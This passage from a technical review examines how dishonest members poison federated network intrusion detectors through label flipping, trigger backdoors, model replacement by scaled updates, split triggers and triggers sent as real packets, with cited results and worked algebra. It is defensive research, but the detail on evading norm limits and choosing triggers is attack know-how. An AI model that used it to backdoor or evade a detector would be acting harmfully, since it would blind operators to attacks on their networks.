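Detectors with the same score can miss anywhere from no attacks to several hundred. An operator would consider the third detector nearly as good as before, since it still raises an alarm for every attack it caught before the poisoning. The first detector lets through four in ten man-in-the-middle attacks.

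Macro-F1 is even less informative about attacks that the detector already identifies badly. In clean training, recall for fingerprinting was only 0.11, so the F1 score for that class was at most about 0.2. A poisoned detector that called every fingerprinting flow normal would lose at most 0.013 of macro-F1 on that class. Yet the clean detector may have labelled many of those flows as port scans or other attacks, which would at least have alerted the operator. Label flipping could remove all of these alarms and barely change macro-F1.

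Averaging over runs could also hide the complete loss of a well-detected attack in a single run. If one run in four lost 0.067 this way and the other three did not change, the average loss would still be 0.017. An operator runs only one federation, and it could be the one that misses the attack.

Aljumaily and colleagues' result shows that two dishonest sites out of ten didn't wreck the detector, but not whether those sites hid a particular attack. Determining that would require the share of each attack class that the detector classifies as normal, before and after the label flipping and separately for each run. The paper gives recall by class only for clean training.

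Overall accuracy has the same weakness, and studies that rely on it disagree widely. Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues, in *Federated Learning Under Attack* (2025), poisoned one member in ten and concluded that label flipping doesn't significantly affect the shared model's accuracy. In *Dependable federated learning for IoT intrusion detection* (2023), by contrast, label flipping left a federated detector 84.3% accurate on CIC-IDS-2017, a widely used dataset of network attacks, and a filter raised accuracy to 97.1%, a difference too large to come from hiding one rare attack.

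### Two hundred honest trees against a hundred

Some federations combine their members' models without averaging parameters. In *BRFID* (Muallem, Kausar and colleagues, 2026), three members each train a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on whether a flow is benign or malicious. Each member contributes 100 trees, and the aggregator combines all 300 into one forest that classifies each flow by majority vote.

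The researchers divided CIC-IDS-2017 unevenly, sending 60% of each attack type to one main member and sharing out the other 40%. One member then flipped the labels of a random 20%, 40% or 60% of its training examples, marking attacks as benign and benign traffic as malicious. The aim was to degrade detection in general rather than to hide a chosen attack.

| Labels flipped by the dishonest member | Accuracy of its own forest | Accuracy of the combined forest |
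|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.96% | 99.96% |
| 20% | 99.82% | 99.94% |
| 40% | 97.65% | 99.94% |
| 60% | 84.33% | 99.96% |

The combined forest hardly changed because the corrupted trees were too few to decide the vote alone. An attack flow passes as benign if at least 151 of the 300 trees vote "benign". Even if all 100 corrupted trees do so, the attacker still needs 51 of the 200 honest trees, about a quarter, to misclassify the flow. That almost never happens on traffic familiar to both honest members.

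Voting also limits the attacker in two ways that FedAvg doesn't. Every member contributes the same number of trees, so an attacker gains nothing by overstating how much data it has. Honest members also don't build their trees from a shared model, so the poison can't spread into their forests from one round to the next. Muallem and colleagues expect poisoning to harm FedAvg more for this reason, but they haven't tested it.

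The 84.33% figure is hard to reconcile with the description of the attack. When labels have only two values, flipping a random 60% of them is the same as reversing them all and then flipping a random 40% back. A forest that was 97.65% accurate with 40% of its labels wrong should therefore be only around 2% accurate with 60% wrong. The experiment may have flipped fewer labels than intended, or flipped them in a different way. The results also come from a single run, so they only weakly support the voting argument.

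Muallem and colleagues suggest that an aggregator with its own labelled test data could catch the dishonest member by measuring the drop in its forest's accuracy. This might work against random label flips. But if the member relabelled only one rare type of attack as benign, its forest would keep almost all of its accuracy, and the aggregator would have little to detect.

The vote would probably also fail if one of the two honest members had never recorded a certain attack and its trees classified that attack as normal traffic, which is the best case for the attacker. Those trees and the 100 corrupted ones would together cast 200 votes for "benign" and outvote the only member that had recorded the attack. The BRFID experiment doesn't cover this situation if every member received some examples of each attack type, as the description suggests.

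## How does a member plant a backdoor that opens on a trigger?

Flipping the labels of common attacks works badly because honest members have labelled the same traffic correctly. A dishonest member can avoid this conflict by adding a pattern that appears in nobody else's data. It alters a few features in some of its attack records, labels those records benign, and trains on them along with the rest of its data. The shared model learns to classify any record containing the pattern as benign, even if the other features clearly indicate an attack. The attacker later adds this pattern, called the trigger, to any attack it wants the detector to miss.

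### From altered records to a backdoor

*Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of trigger for intrusion detectors. A replacement trigger sets chosen features to fixed values, such as a particular TCP port number that always leads to a benign verdict. An addition trigger adds a fixed amount to a feature's existing value. *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2025) uses a replacement trigger against a threat detector for vehicles. The attacker sets two of the 22 input features, both for position, to fixed values such as zero and changes the labels of the altered records.

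For a classifier of flow records, the dishonest member proceeds as follows:

1. It selects some of its attack records and leaves the others as they are.
2. It writes the trigger into the selected records and labels them benign.
3. It trains the shared model on the triggered records, the untouched attack records with their correct labels, and its normal traffic.
4. It sends in the resulting update as usual.

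The untouched attack records contain the same kinds of attack as the records with the trigger, but under the opposite label, so the model can fit both only by relying on the trigger. Without the untouched records, the member's copy might learn that these attacks are benign, which amounts to label flipping. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, had a similar problem with an early image classifier. They needed 20,000 ordinary images to train a backdoor that opened on a pattern of pixels. With fewer, the model put most images into the attacker's class, whether or not they carried the pattern.

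Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, describe the attacker's aim as a sum of two losses. If $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, and $\varphi$ is the operation that writes the trigger into a record, the aim for an intrusion detector is

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{i \in D} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big) \;+\; \sum_{i \in D_p} L\big(f_\theta(\varphi(x_i)),\, \text{benign}\big).$$

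The first sum keeps the detector accurate on the ordinary records $D$, and the second makes it accept the triggered records $D_p$. The two aims barely conflict if the trigger is rare.

### Why honest data hardly correct the lesson

Suppose the simple classifier from the label-flipping example computes the score $s = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$, where $x_j$ is the value of feature $j$ and $w_j$ is its weight. As before, $p$ is the probability that the flow is benign. With learning rate $\eta$, one training step on a flow labelled benign raises each weight by $\eta(1-p)x_j$, and one on a flow labelled malicious lowers each weight by $\eta p x_j$. In both cases, a feature with a value of zero keeps its weight.

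Suppose three features are zero in all ordinary traffic, and the attacker sets each of them to 4. One training step on a triggered record raises each of the three weights by $4\eta(1-p)$. The score multiplies each weight by its feature's value, which is again 4, so the three features together raise the record's score by $48\eta(1-p)$. A feature with a value of 1 would raise it by only $\eta(1-p)$, so nearly all of the increase comes from the trigger.

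An attack flow with a $p$ of 0.02 has a score of about −3.9. Since the trigger adds 12 times the weight of one trigger feature, the flow passes as benign once each of the three weights exceeds about 0.33. Honest members can't prevent this, because their records contain only zeros in those features, so their training doesn't change the three weights. If two of ten equal members return 0.65 for each weight every round, the shared weight moves a fifth of the remaining distance to 0.65 each round and passes 0.33 in the fourth.

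With plain label flipping, perhaps 10% or 20% of the federation's port scans carry the wrong label. But all port scans with the trigger are mislabeled, however many ordinary scans the honest members have recorded, so there are no correctly labeled scans with the trigger to offset the attacker's influence on the model.

The same rule applies to the first layer of a neural network, where the weights leading out of a feature change in proportion to that feature's value. Training by honest members still changes the later layers, which may weaken the backdoor indirectly.

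Features that traffic rarely uses make good triggers because honest members have few records that would reverse what the backdoor teaches the detector about them. These features also carry little information, so overwriting them barely affects the detector's accuracy on other traffic. A common value, such as the port for encrypted web traffic, would work less well because honest members have many attack records with that port, all labelled malicious, and training on them would push its weight back down.

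Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured how the rarity of a trigger's words affects a backdoor in a model that predicts the next word. Their backdoor made the model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". When they replaced "is", which occurred 8.6 million times in their data, with "tastes", which occurred 11,000 times, they needed an update half as large. The result is old and concerns language, but the mechanism should be much the same for flow records.

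### Two oilfield sites out of ten

The clearest test on flow records comes from the ten-site oilfield experiment, in which Aljumaily and colleagues ranked the features by their correlation with the classes and kept the top 80. Their trigger set the three lowest-ranked of those 80 features to 4.0. Two dishonest sites wrote this trigger into half of their attack samples and relabelled them "Normal". The two sites then trained as usual and sent their updates without enlarging them.

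Under FedAvg with no defence, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 1.000 over ten random runs. The test data contain roughly 24,600 attack flows from 14 classes, so on average at most about a dozen of them could still have raised an alarm once they carried the trigger. Macro-F1 on clean data fell only slightly, from 0.706 to 0.693.

The same two sites had also tried targeted label flipping, which makes the comparison unusually direct:

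| | Targeted label flipping | Trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Share of their attack flows that the two sites relabel | All | Half |
| Features altered | None | 3 of 80 |
| Wrongly labelled share of the inputs that should pass | About 20% on average | 100% |
| Macro-F1 under FedAvg | 0.689 | 0.693 |
| ASR under FedAvg | Not reported | 1.000 |

The sites used half as many false labels and gained a way to hide every class of attack. But the attacker has to add the trigger to each attack, whereas successful label flipping hides the attack traffic without any change to it.

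The two dishonest sites hold a fifth of the attack flows on average, so they put the trigger into about 9,700 records, or 5.5% of the ten sites' training data. The backdoor probably required only a small change to the model, since just 72 of the network's 2,319 parameters connect the three trigger features to the next layer. Aljumaily and colleagues found that the backdoor updates were small and pointed in much the same direction as an update computed on clean data, which makes sense because most of a dishonest site's data was still correctly labelled.

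The paper doesn't report how often an unpoisoned detector accepts the triggered flows. The rate is probably low, because only about 5% of these flows passed under one of the defences in the same experiment.

Two details of the design favour the attacker. A feature with low correlation can be one that is almost always empty, so the three features may have been close to the ideal case in the linear example. The value of 4.0 is also probably extreme. The researchers don't specify whether they standardised the features, but if they did, 4.0 is four standard deviations above the average. They wrote this value into finished flow records rather than producing it with actual packets.

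### How large the trigger has to be

Tusar and Sazid (2026), in *When Does Trust Help?*, studied backdoors in federated detectors using three datasets of network flows: CSE-CIC-IDS2018, NF-ToN-IoT and NF-UNSW-NB15-v2. When they varied the size of the trigger, a magnitude of 0.5 gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.40 without any defence, while a magnitude of 2 gave an ASR close to 1.0 even with defences.

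The linear example predicts this kind of steep rise. The trigger's value affects the score twice, once when training changes the weight and again when the detector computes the score, so a training step on a trigger of magnitude 2 has 16 times the effect of a step on one of magnitude 0.5. A small trigger also overlaps with the feature's ordinary variation, so some honest members' attack records contain similar values with the correct label, and training on them weakens the backdoor.

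The perfect score in the oilfield experiment therefore applies to a large trigger. An attacker who can change a feature only slightly should expect a lower score, at least without changing the update itself.

### Replacing the shared model in one round

The oilfield sites sent whatever update their training produced. Bagdasaryan and colleagues calculated how much a dishonest member must enlarge its update to overwrite the shared model completely, and called the method model replacement.

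Suppose $n$ members have equal weight, the current shared model is $w_t$, and the attacker has trained a backdoored model $X$. The new shared model is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{n}\Big(u_a + \sum_{\text{honest}} u_k\Big),$$

where $u_a$ is the attacker's update. Setting $w_{t+1} = X$ and solving for $u_a$ gives

$$u_a = n\,(X - w_t) - \sum_{\text{honest}} u_k \;\approx\; n\,(X - w_t).$$

The attacker doesn't know the honest updates, so it leaves them out of its calculation. This is a reasonable approximation late in training, when the honest updates are small or mostly cancel because they point in different directions. The attacker then only has to multiply its own update by $n$. The resulting shared model is $X$ plus the honest updates' contribution to the average.

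Suppose a parameter starts at 0.50 in a federation of ten members, and an attacker wants it to be 0.60. The attacker submits $0.50 + 10 \times 0.10 = 1.50$. If the nine honest members leave the parameter at 0.50, the average is $(9 \times 0.50 + 1.50)/10 = 0.60$. If they all lower it to 0.49, the average is 0.591, so the attacker still achieves most of the intended increase.

When members have different weights, the attacker multiplies its update by one divided by its share of the total weight. A member with half the total weight only needs to double its update, whether it holds half the data or only claims to.

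Several attackers can share the work. Two members who triple their updates in a federation of ten have a combined influence of

$$2 \times 3 \times \tfrac{1}{10} = 0.6$$

instead of 0.2. The other eight members keep their combined weight of 0.8, so the effective weights now add up to 1.4. If the honest updates cancel, the shared model moves 60% of the way to $X$ in one round. When the attackers aim at the same $X$ every time, it has covered 94% of the distance after three rounds, compared with 49% without the enlargement. To replace the model in a single round, each of the two would have to multiply its update by five.

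Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with 100 simulated participants. The aggregator divided each update by 100, so the attacker multiplied its own update by 100. One attacker, in one round, immediately raised the backdoor's accuracy to almost 100%. Poisoning the training data without enlarging the update failed in the same test. These results on image models are dated, but the algebra applies to any model that an aggregator averages.

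*Data and Model Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Wireless Federated Learning*, a survey by Wan, Qu and colleagues (2023), concludes that backdoors from data poisoning are generally weaker and easier to remove than those from model poisoning. The oilfield result seems to contradict this, since data poisoning alone reached an ASR of 1.000. The difference probably comes from the size of the federation and the length of the attack. The two sites made up a fifth of the members and took part in all 30 rounds. In the 2018 image experiments, data poisoning also did well once the attacker controlled 20% of the participants and could repeat the attack. Model replacement mainly helps an attacker who has a small share of the weight or few chances to take part.

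Aljumaily and colleagues also ran the oilfield backdoor with tripled updates, but they report its ASR only for aggregators with defences. Under plain FedAvg, the ASR was already 1.000 without tripling, so tripling could hardly have raised it.

### What enlargement costs the attacker

Multiplying an update by ten also multiplies its norm by ten. The norm is the length of the update, the square root of the sum of the squared parameter changes. An aggregator can check it without knowing anything about the member's traffic.

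The oilfield study gives an idea of how conspicuous this is. Aljumaily and colleagues compared each honest update with a reference update that the aggregator computed on its own clean data. Over the first six rounds of one clean run, the median honest update was 1.22 times as long as the reference, and the longest was 2.07 times as long. The following lengths assume that a backdoor update starts at the honest median:

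| Attackers out of ten | Enlargement | Combined influence | Length of each update, relative to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | None | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Two | 3 times | 0.6 | 3.7 |
| Two | 5 times | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| One | 10 times | 1.0 | 12.2 |

If the attackers don't enlarge their updates, these are as long as anyone else's. Tripling them makes them almost twice as long as the longest honest update. A lone attacker who wants to replace the model outright has to send an update nearly six times that length.

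Attackers can soften this trade-off. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained with a low learning rate, which keeps the backdoored model $X$ close to the shared model and leaves less to enlarge. They also found that full replacement was often unnecessary. In the word-prediction model, a factor below 100 still gave the backdoor high accuracy. If the aggregator rejects any update longer than a known limit $S$, the attacker can choose the largest factor that will pass:

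$$\gamma = \frac{S}{\lVert X - w_t \rVert}.$$

The oilfield study sets the limit at 3.5 times the reference. At that limit, an update of median length could grow by a factor of about 2.9, and two attackers out of ten would still have a combined influence of 0.57.

### Splitting the trigger among colluding members

Attackers who control several members can also divide the trigger among them. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) introduced this distributed backdoor attack in *DBA*. Each dishonest member trains on one piece of the trigger, and the attacker later uses the complete trigger. If the trigger had three flow features, each of three members would alter a different one. This is meant to make each update look less unusual than one trained on the whole trigger. Xie and colleagues tested the attack on three image datasets and a loan dataset.

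Later papers concluded that splitting the trigger in itself makes backdoors stronger and more persistent. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, argue that this conclusion came from an unfair comparison. The original work compared four attackers holding pieces of the trigger with a single attacker holding all of it, so the split attack also had four times as many attackers. None of the 19 distributed backdoor studies they reviewed compared split and full triggers with the same attackers.

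They then made that comparison in 875 federated training runs on image classifiers. Adding attackers raised the attack success rate (ASR) in every seed, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the ASR by anywhere from −16.5 to +18.5 points when both versions had equal opportunity for tuning. In a partial repeat of the original experiment, the split attack retained 8.5 points more than a single attacker after 100 rounds of honest training, but four attackers who all used the full trigger retained 22.8 points more.

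Splitting the trigger can also weaken the attack. *Unveiling Hidden Threats* (2025) describes a dilution effect, in which split triggers need more poisoned samples to stay effective. In small image networks, Lian and colleagues found that the split attack trailed the full trigger by up to 56.1 points after short local training, but the gap disappeared when the attackers trained for longer.

Researchers also disagree about what the model learns from the pieces. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark of federated backdoor attacks, states that the backdoor opens only when all the necessary pieces are present, but Lian and colleagues found that none of their 60 models trained on pieces needed every piece. In those models, the best single piece was typically 86% as successful as the full trigger, compared with typically 19% for one piece in models trained on the full trigger.

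The linear example shows how this could happen with flow records. If every poisoned record contains all three features, their weights add up, so each needs to reach only 0.33. A member who trains on a single feature has to raise its weight to about 1 for that feature to be enough by itself. After enough rounds, the shared model could accept an attack that carries any one of the three. This would help an attacker who can't set all the features in every attack, and a defender who tested only the complete trigger would miss that one feature is enough. The experiments behind the 86% figure all used images, and the position of the pieces changed the results considerably, so the numbers may not hold for flow records.

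### Triggers that a program designs

The triggers so far are fixed patterns that the attacker chooses by hand, but an attacker can also use optimisation to find a pattern that the current model learns easily. *BackFed* describes two such methods from work on images. In A3FL, one dishonest participant optimises a small patch on its own data and shares it with the others. In IBA, the attackers train a neural network, called a generator, to add a trigger to an input. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) describes a version for split triggers, in which the attacker finds the internal neuron that responds most strongly to the desired class and adjusts the trigger to activate that neuron as much as possible.

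For a flow detector, a generator would make small changes to permitted features of an attack record so that the detector is more likely to label it benign. The changes could differ from record to record, which would leave a defender with no single suspicious value to look for, such as the 4.0 in the oilfield trigger. Since every member receives the shared model each round, the attacker could also retrain the generator as the detector changes.

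Optimised triggers make the attack success rate (ASR) harder to interpret, because a machine-learning model can misclassify adversarial examples even when nobody has poisoned its training. Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker has altered to fool a model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore consider pixel triggers weaker than adversarial examples, since the attacker must both poison the model and alter every input later. An attacker who can change flow features freely might not need a backdoor.

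This objection is weaker against a fixed trigger on features that the clean detector hardly uses. To evade an unpoisoned detector, an attacker generally has to change features that affect its classification, and some of those may be essential to the attack. A backdoor lets the attacker choose features that don't matter to the attack and set them to the same values for every attack type. But a generator trained against the current model may produce records that an unpoisoned detector would also classify as benign, in which case the ASR overstates the effect of the poisoning.

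## Can a trigger be sent as real network traffic?

The federated experiments so far have created triggers by editing feature values in a table. Aljumaily and colleagues set three columns of their flow records to 4.0, and Tusar and Sazid added a number to the first few columns of theirs. An attacker can only send packets, and the victim's software computes the features from them, so the attacker can't edit those values directly.

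A dishonest member faces this limit only when it launches the attack. It prepares its own training data, so it can poison the detector with records that no network could produce. But the attack has to pass a detector in someone else's network, and if no packets can produce the trigger there, the attacker can never use the backdoor. A hacked device faces the limit during both poisoning and attack, because it has to send the poison as traffic too.

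### Rows that no packets could produce

Suppose a one-way flow has 11 packets with an average gap of 0.2 seconds, so it lasts 2 seconds. An attacker editing the table changes the duration to 4 seconds and the average gap to 0.1, and leaves the packet count alone. The edited row is impossible, because 11 packets have ten gaps, and ten gaps averaging 0.1 seconds last 1 second:

$$\text{duration} = (\text{packets} - 1) \times \text{average gap}.$$

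Real traffic with the new duration and gap would need 41 packets, and the 30 extra packets would also raise the byte count. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) gives a similar example, in which an attacker can't lengthen a flow while shortening the gaps in both directions.

The sender does control the pauses between its own packets. If it doubles every pause, the average gap becomes 0.4 seconds and the flow lasts 4 seconds. Both features change together, and the packet and byte counts stay the same.

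The protocol also limits what an attacker can send. For example, *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) points out that a machine can't acknowledge data before the data arrive. *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2024) makes edited rows more realistic by changing linked features together. But even if a row satisfies all the equations, the attacker still has to find packets that produce it.

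The host at the other end of the connection also determines part of the flow record. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) treats 42 of 82 flow features as controllable by an attacker, and the other 40 include all statistics on the returning packets. Even 42 overstates the attacker's control, because the attacker can't set all of these features independently. The list includes both the standard deviation and the variance of packet length, and each determines the other. It also includes the average packet length over the whole flow, which depends partly on the replies.

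The oilfield trigger may or may not be possible. Aljumaily and colleagues built some of their features as yes/no flags, such as one for each of the 15 most common destination ports. If a trigger feature was a flag and the researchers didn't standardise it, it could only be 0 or 1, never 4.0. If they did, its "yes" value would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-s}{s}},$$

where $s$ is the share of flows with the flag on. This equals 4.0 only if the flag is on in one flow out of 17. For a flag that is on in 1% of flows, the value is about 10, which would probably open the backdoor as well, since a larger value pushes the score further. But a flow has only one destination port, so no packets could turn on two port flags at once.

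### A header field that the sender sets

*Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* calls direct changes to flow records unrealistic and bases its trigger on a feature that a sender can easily change in real packets. Every packet header has a time-to-live (TTL) value, which the sender sets and each router on the way lowers by one. In the study's dataset, the highest TTL in a flow was always between 62 and 64. The researchers set this maximum to 66 in 1% of the records, half of them malicious, and relabelled the malicious ones benign.

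The detector normally caught 91.3% of malicious flows, but it caught only 5.2% with the trigger and none when the trigger also set the flow's lowest TTL to 61. The researchers still edited finished records, and some of those edits may be impossible too. A single-packet flow can't have a highest TTL of 66 and a lowest of 61, but an attacker could produce both values in a flow with at least two packets.

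The sender also controls timing, and *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) shows how an attacker can use it to evade a detector without any poisoning. The attacker slightly shifts the timing of its own packets so that some fall into a different window when the detector computes its statistics. This weakened detection of attack flows with many packets but barely affected the others, so an attacker who controls a feature can't always change it enough to evade detection.

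### Triggers in packet recordings

*PCAP-Backdoor* (Chathoth and Lee, 2025) describes an attack that puts the trigger in the packets instead of the feature table. The attacker inserts short bursts of extra packets into a packet capture, which is a recording of raw traffic, and the usual software then computes the features from the altered recording. The attacker has no access to that software.

Extra packets can act as a trigger because the detector's features summarise recent traffic. The detector was a neural network that took 115 statistics as input, such as the average and spread of recent traffic from one address or between two addresses. A burst of extra packets shifts many of these statistics at once. Because the shift comes from real packets, the resulting combination of values is one that real traffic can produce.

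Chathoth and Lee used one dataset from an industrial control system in which an electric motor simulated a liquid pump, and another with over seven million packets from nine IoT devices. In the main test, 2% of the training data came from the altered recording. This percentage is a different measure from the poisoned data rate used for DÏoT, because the altered traffic contained no malware.

| Dataset | Attack type | ASR with 2% altered data | False labels needed without a trigger |
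|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial | Modbus flooding | 0.98 | 60% |
| Industrial | ICMP flooding | 0.97 | 35% |
| Industrial | TCP SYN flooding | 0.82 | 45% |
| Industrial | Man-in-the-middle | 0.78 | 40% |
| IoT | ARP attack | 0.98 | 40% |
| IoT | Wiretapping | 0.95 | 35% |
| IoT | Fuzzing | 0.92 | 15% |
| IoT | Mirai | 0.39 | 80% |

For detectors trained on all the attack types in a dataset together, the attack success rate (ASR) was 0.85 on the industrial data and 0.72 on the IoT data. Detectors with other neural network designs were also vulnerable and remained at least 99% accurate on traffic without the trigger, though 10% of the data in this test was altered.

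The last column makes the trigger look somewhat better than it is, because it shows the share of labels an attacker has to flip to hide every attack, and the trigger never hid all of them.

Mirai is the exception, which matters because it is the malware most associated with IoT devices. Chathoth and Lee suspect that each device in the Mirai recording sent too few packets to carry much poison. The ASR rose when they altered traffic from all the IP addresses, and also when they sent the trigger packets in quicker succession. However, they label the 0.39 result "All IP" in their table, so it isn't clear whether one device or all of them produced it.

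Poisoning may not explain all of the success. Extra packets change the statistics of the attack traffic, so an unpoisoned detector might miss it too. Chathoth and Lee don't report how an unpoisoned detector performs on the same traffic.

The researchers also never sent the packets. They inserted them into a recording and checked that Wireshark, a program for inspecting traffic, gave no warnings. For two-way traffic, they wrote the replies too. On a live network, a reply has to come from another machine, so the attacker would need one that answers as planned. Still, inserting packets into a recording is much closer to sending real traffic than setting a number in a column of a dataset.

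### Why the labels can stay correct

In the oilfield experiment, the dishonest sites put the trigger into attack records and labelled them benign. Chathoth and Lee's attacker contributes only benign traffic, correctly labelled. The victim collects the malicious examples from sources it trusts, and those examples never contain the trigger. Because the trigger appears only in benign training traffic, the model learns to treat it as a sign that traffic is benign. The attacker later adds the same trigger packets to an attack so that the model will classify it as benign.

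In clean-label poisoning, hacked devices can plant a backdoor in a classifier even though someone else assigns the labels. A device only has to send some unusual but harmless packets while doing its normal job. An honest operator then correctly labels its traffic as normal.

In most of Chathoth and Lee's tests, the altered traffic came from only one of the nine devices. The trigger still worked on attack traffic from the others, and the ASR varied little between devices. This is probably because all the devices share one model, which learns from statistics such as packet sizes and the gaps between packets rather than from device identity. In a system like DÏoT, which has a separate model for each device type, a backdoor would probably affect only the type that the attacker had hacked.

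Correct labels make the attack weaker, though. In the simple classifier from the earlier sections, training on a flow labelled benign raises its score in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's probability for "benign". This factor is 0.98 for an attack flow falsely labelled benign with a $p$ of 0.02, but 0.02 for a truly benign flow with a $p$ of 0.98.

False labels also train the model to let the trigger override everything else. Correctly labelled data never combine the trigger with an attack, so the model learns the trigger as just one more sign of benign traffic, which a strong sign of an attack can still outweigh. This may be why the ASR varied so much between attack types.

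### An earlier attack with correct labels

In *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, Severi and colleagues (2023) had already studied an attacker who can't freely change labels. This attacker can tamper with a network flow classifier's training data, but not with any other part of the training. They designed the trigger using interpretability techniques, which estimate how much each feature influences a model's output.

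If the aim is to find features that the model relies on, this choice is the opposite of the oilfield trigger, which used three of the least informative features. The difference would make sense, because a trigger planted with correct labels has to outweigh the signs of an attack without help from false labels.

### From one model to a federation

None of the experiments with correct labels used federated learning. Severi and colleagues trained a single model on all the data in one place. So did Chathoth and Lee, although their paper, *PCAP-Backdoor*, lists federated learning among its index terms.

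| Study | Where the trigger goes | Labels | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aljumaily and colleagues | Finished flow records | False | Federated |
| Tusar and Sazid | Finished flow records | False | Federated |
| *Active Paths* | TTL fields of finished records | False | Central |
| Severi and colleagues | Training data of a flow classifier | Correct | Central |
| Chathoth and Lee | Packets in a recording | Correct | Central |

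The federated studies used triggers that may be impossible to send as real traffic. The studies with more realistic triggers didn't use a federation, so we can only infer how well a packet-level trigger would survive averaging.

Averaging doesn't automatically protect the detector. If every member takes one training step on all its data between averages, FedAvg produces the same model as one step on the pooled data. If two percent of the pooled data is poisoned, the effect is then the same whether the poison is spread over all the members or concentrated in one.

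But a single member may not be able to supply that much. The following figures assume members with equal amounts of data and poison from only one of them:

| Poison in the whole federation | Share of that member's data, 10 members | Share of that member's data, 100 members |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 50% |
| 1% | 10% | 100% |
| 2% | 20% | Not possible |

One hacked camera might account for a tenth of a household's traffic, but could hardly account for half. In a large federation, an attacker would need hacked devices behind several gateways to match the shares in the central experiments.

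Members usually take many training steps between averages, which probably weakens the backdoor further. The poisoned member's copy of the model soon classifies the triggered traffic as benign with high confidence, and further training on that traffic then changes the copy little. Averaging keeps only that member's share of the total change.

Honest members are also more likely to undo a trigger made of packets than one written into empty columns. Extra packets change ordinary statistics, such as average packet size, that appear in every member's data. Some honest members will have recorded attacks with similar values, and training on those attacks counteracts the trigger.

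The timing of the poisoning may also matter. Chathoth and Lee's detector was trained on data that contained the triggers from the start, when a simple classifier gives every flow a $p$ of about 0.5 and each benign example pushes with a force of 0.5. A federated detector already in service would be confident about most benign traffic, so examples from a device hacked later would push with a force nearer 0.02, unless the trigger made the device's traffic look suspicious at first.

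The same packets can also look different to different members. A packet that reaches one site with a TTL of 66 reaches another site one router further away with a TTL of 65. If members standardise features using their own averages, a burst of traffic that stands out in a quiet home may barely stand out in a busy plant. A dishonest member can falsify its own labels to avoid the weakness of poisoning with correct labels, but its trigger still has to work on a network it may never have seen.

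## How many members must the attacker control?

No fixed number or share works in every federation. In one series of tests, a single dishonest member out of ten hid from 17% to almost 100% of its attacks, depending only on which feature served as the trigger. The number needed also depends on how much weight the attackers have, how often they take part, and how quickly honest training undoes the damage.

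### Why there is no fixed threshold

A simplified model shows how these factors combine. Let $D$ be the strength of the backdoor in the shared model, where 0 means absent and 1 means as strong as in the attackers' own copies. In each round, the attackers have a combined weight of $a$ and return copies at full strength. The honest members start from $D$, and their training removes a fraction $r$ of it. Averaging then gives a new strength of

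$$D' = a + (1-a)(1-r)\,D,$$

which after enough rounds settles at

$$D^* = \frac{a}{a + (1-a)\,r}.$$

| Attackers' combined weight | Honest training removes nothing | Removes 5% a round | Removes half a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 17% | 2% |
| 10% | 100% | 69% | 18% |
| 20% | 100% | 83% | 33% |

A trigger in features that are empty in everyone else's data is close to the first case, while an attack that many honest members have recorded and labelled correctly is more like the last. The size of the trigger also affects how strong the backdoor must be before the detector misses an attack.

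If honest training removes none of the backdoor, any share of the weight is eventually enough. The backdoor passes half strength after 7 rounds if attackers hold 10% of the weight, after 69 if they hold 1%, and after 693 if they hold 0.1%. A study of language models, *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026), likewise found that the backdoor signal peaked after fewer rounds when more members were affected.

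Attackers can have more weight in the aggregate than their share of the members. FedAvg gives more weight to members that report more data, and enlarging an update has much the same effect. *Receiver-Domain Behavioral Probing for Backdoor-Resilient Federated GPS Spoofing Detection in UAV Networks* (2026), a study of drones that detect fake GPS signals, describes attackers who gain influence under a different rule by overstating their models' accuracy when the aggregator uses that figure without checking it.

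A defence can raise the number of members an attacker must control. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) tested a general-purpose filter with one to five attackers among the ten members sampled in each round. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed near 1% with one or two attackers. With five, it averaged only 8% but reached 14% by the last round.

### One dishonest member and 196 possible triggers

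In *Parameterizing poisoning attacks in federated learning-based intrusion detection*, Merzouk, Cuppens and colleagues (2023) varied the choice and number of trigger features, the number of members, and how many members were dishonest. Merzouk's doctoral thesis, *A Landscape of Adversarial Threats to Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection* (2024), reprints the study.

The researchers used UNSW-NB15, a public dataset of 82,332 flows, 55% of them attacks, recorded over 31 hours in an emulated network. They split it into 1,000 parts of 82 flows each and drew the members of each simulated federation from these parts. The members trained a small neural network together for 100 rounds, and the researchers ran every setting 100 times. Dishonest members set the trigger feature to the highest value in the training data, labelled the altered records benign and trained as usual, without enlarging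 their updates.

The first test had ten members, one of them dishonest, and a single trigger feature. Across 196 candidate features, the median attack success rate (ASR) was 67%. The strongest trigger, the value CON in the connection-state field, reached 99.99%. The weakest, the time-to-live (TTL) value of packets from the source, reached 17%.

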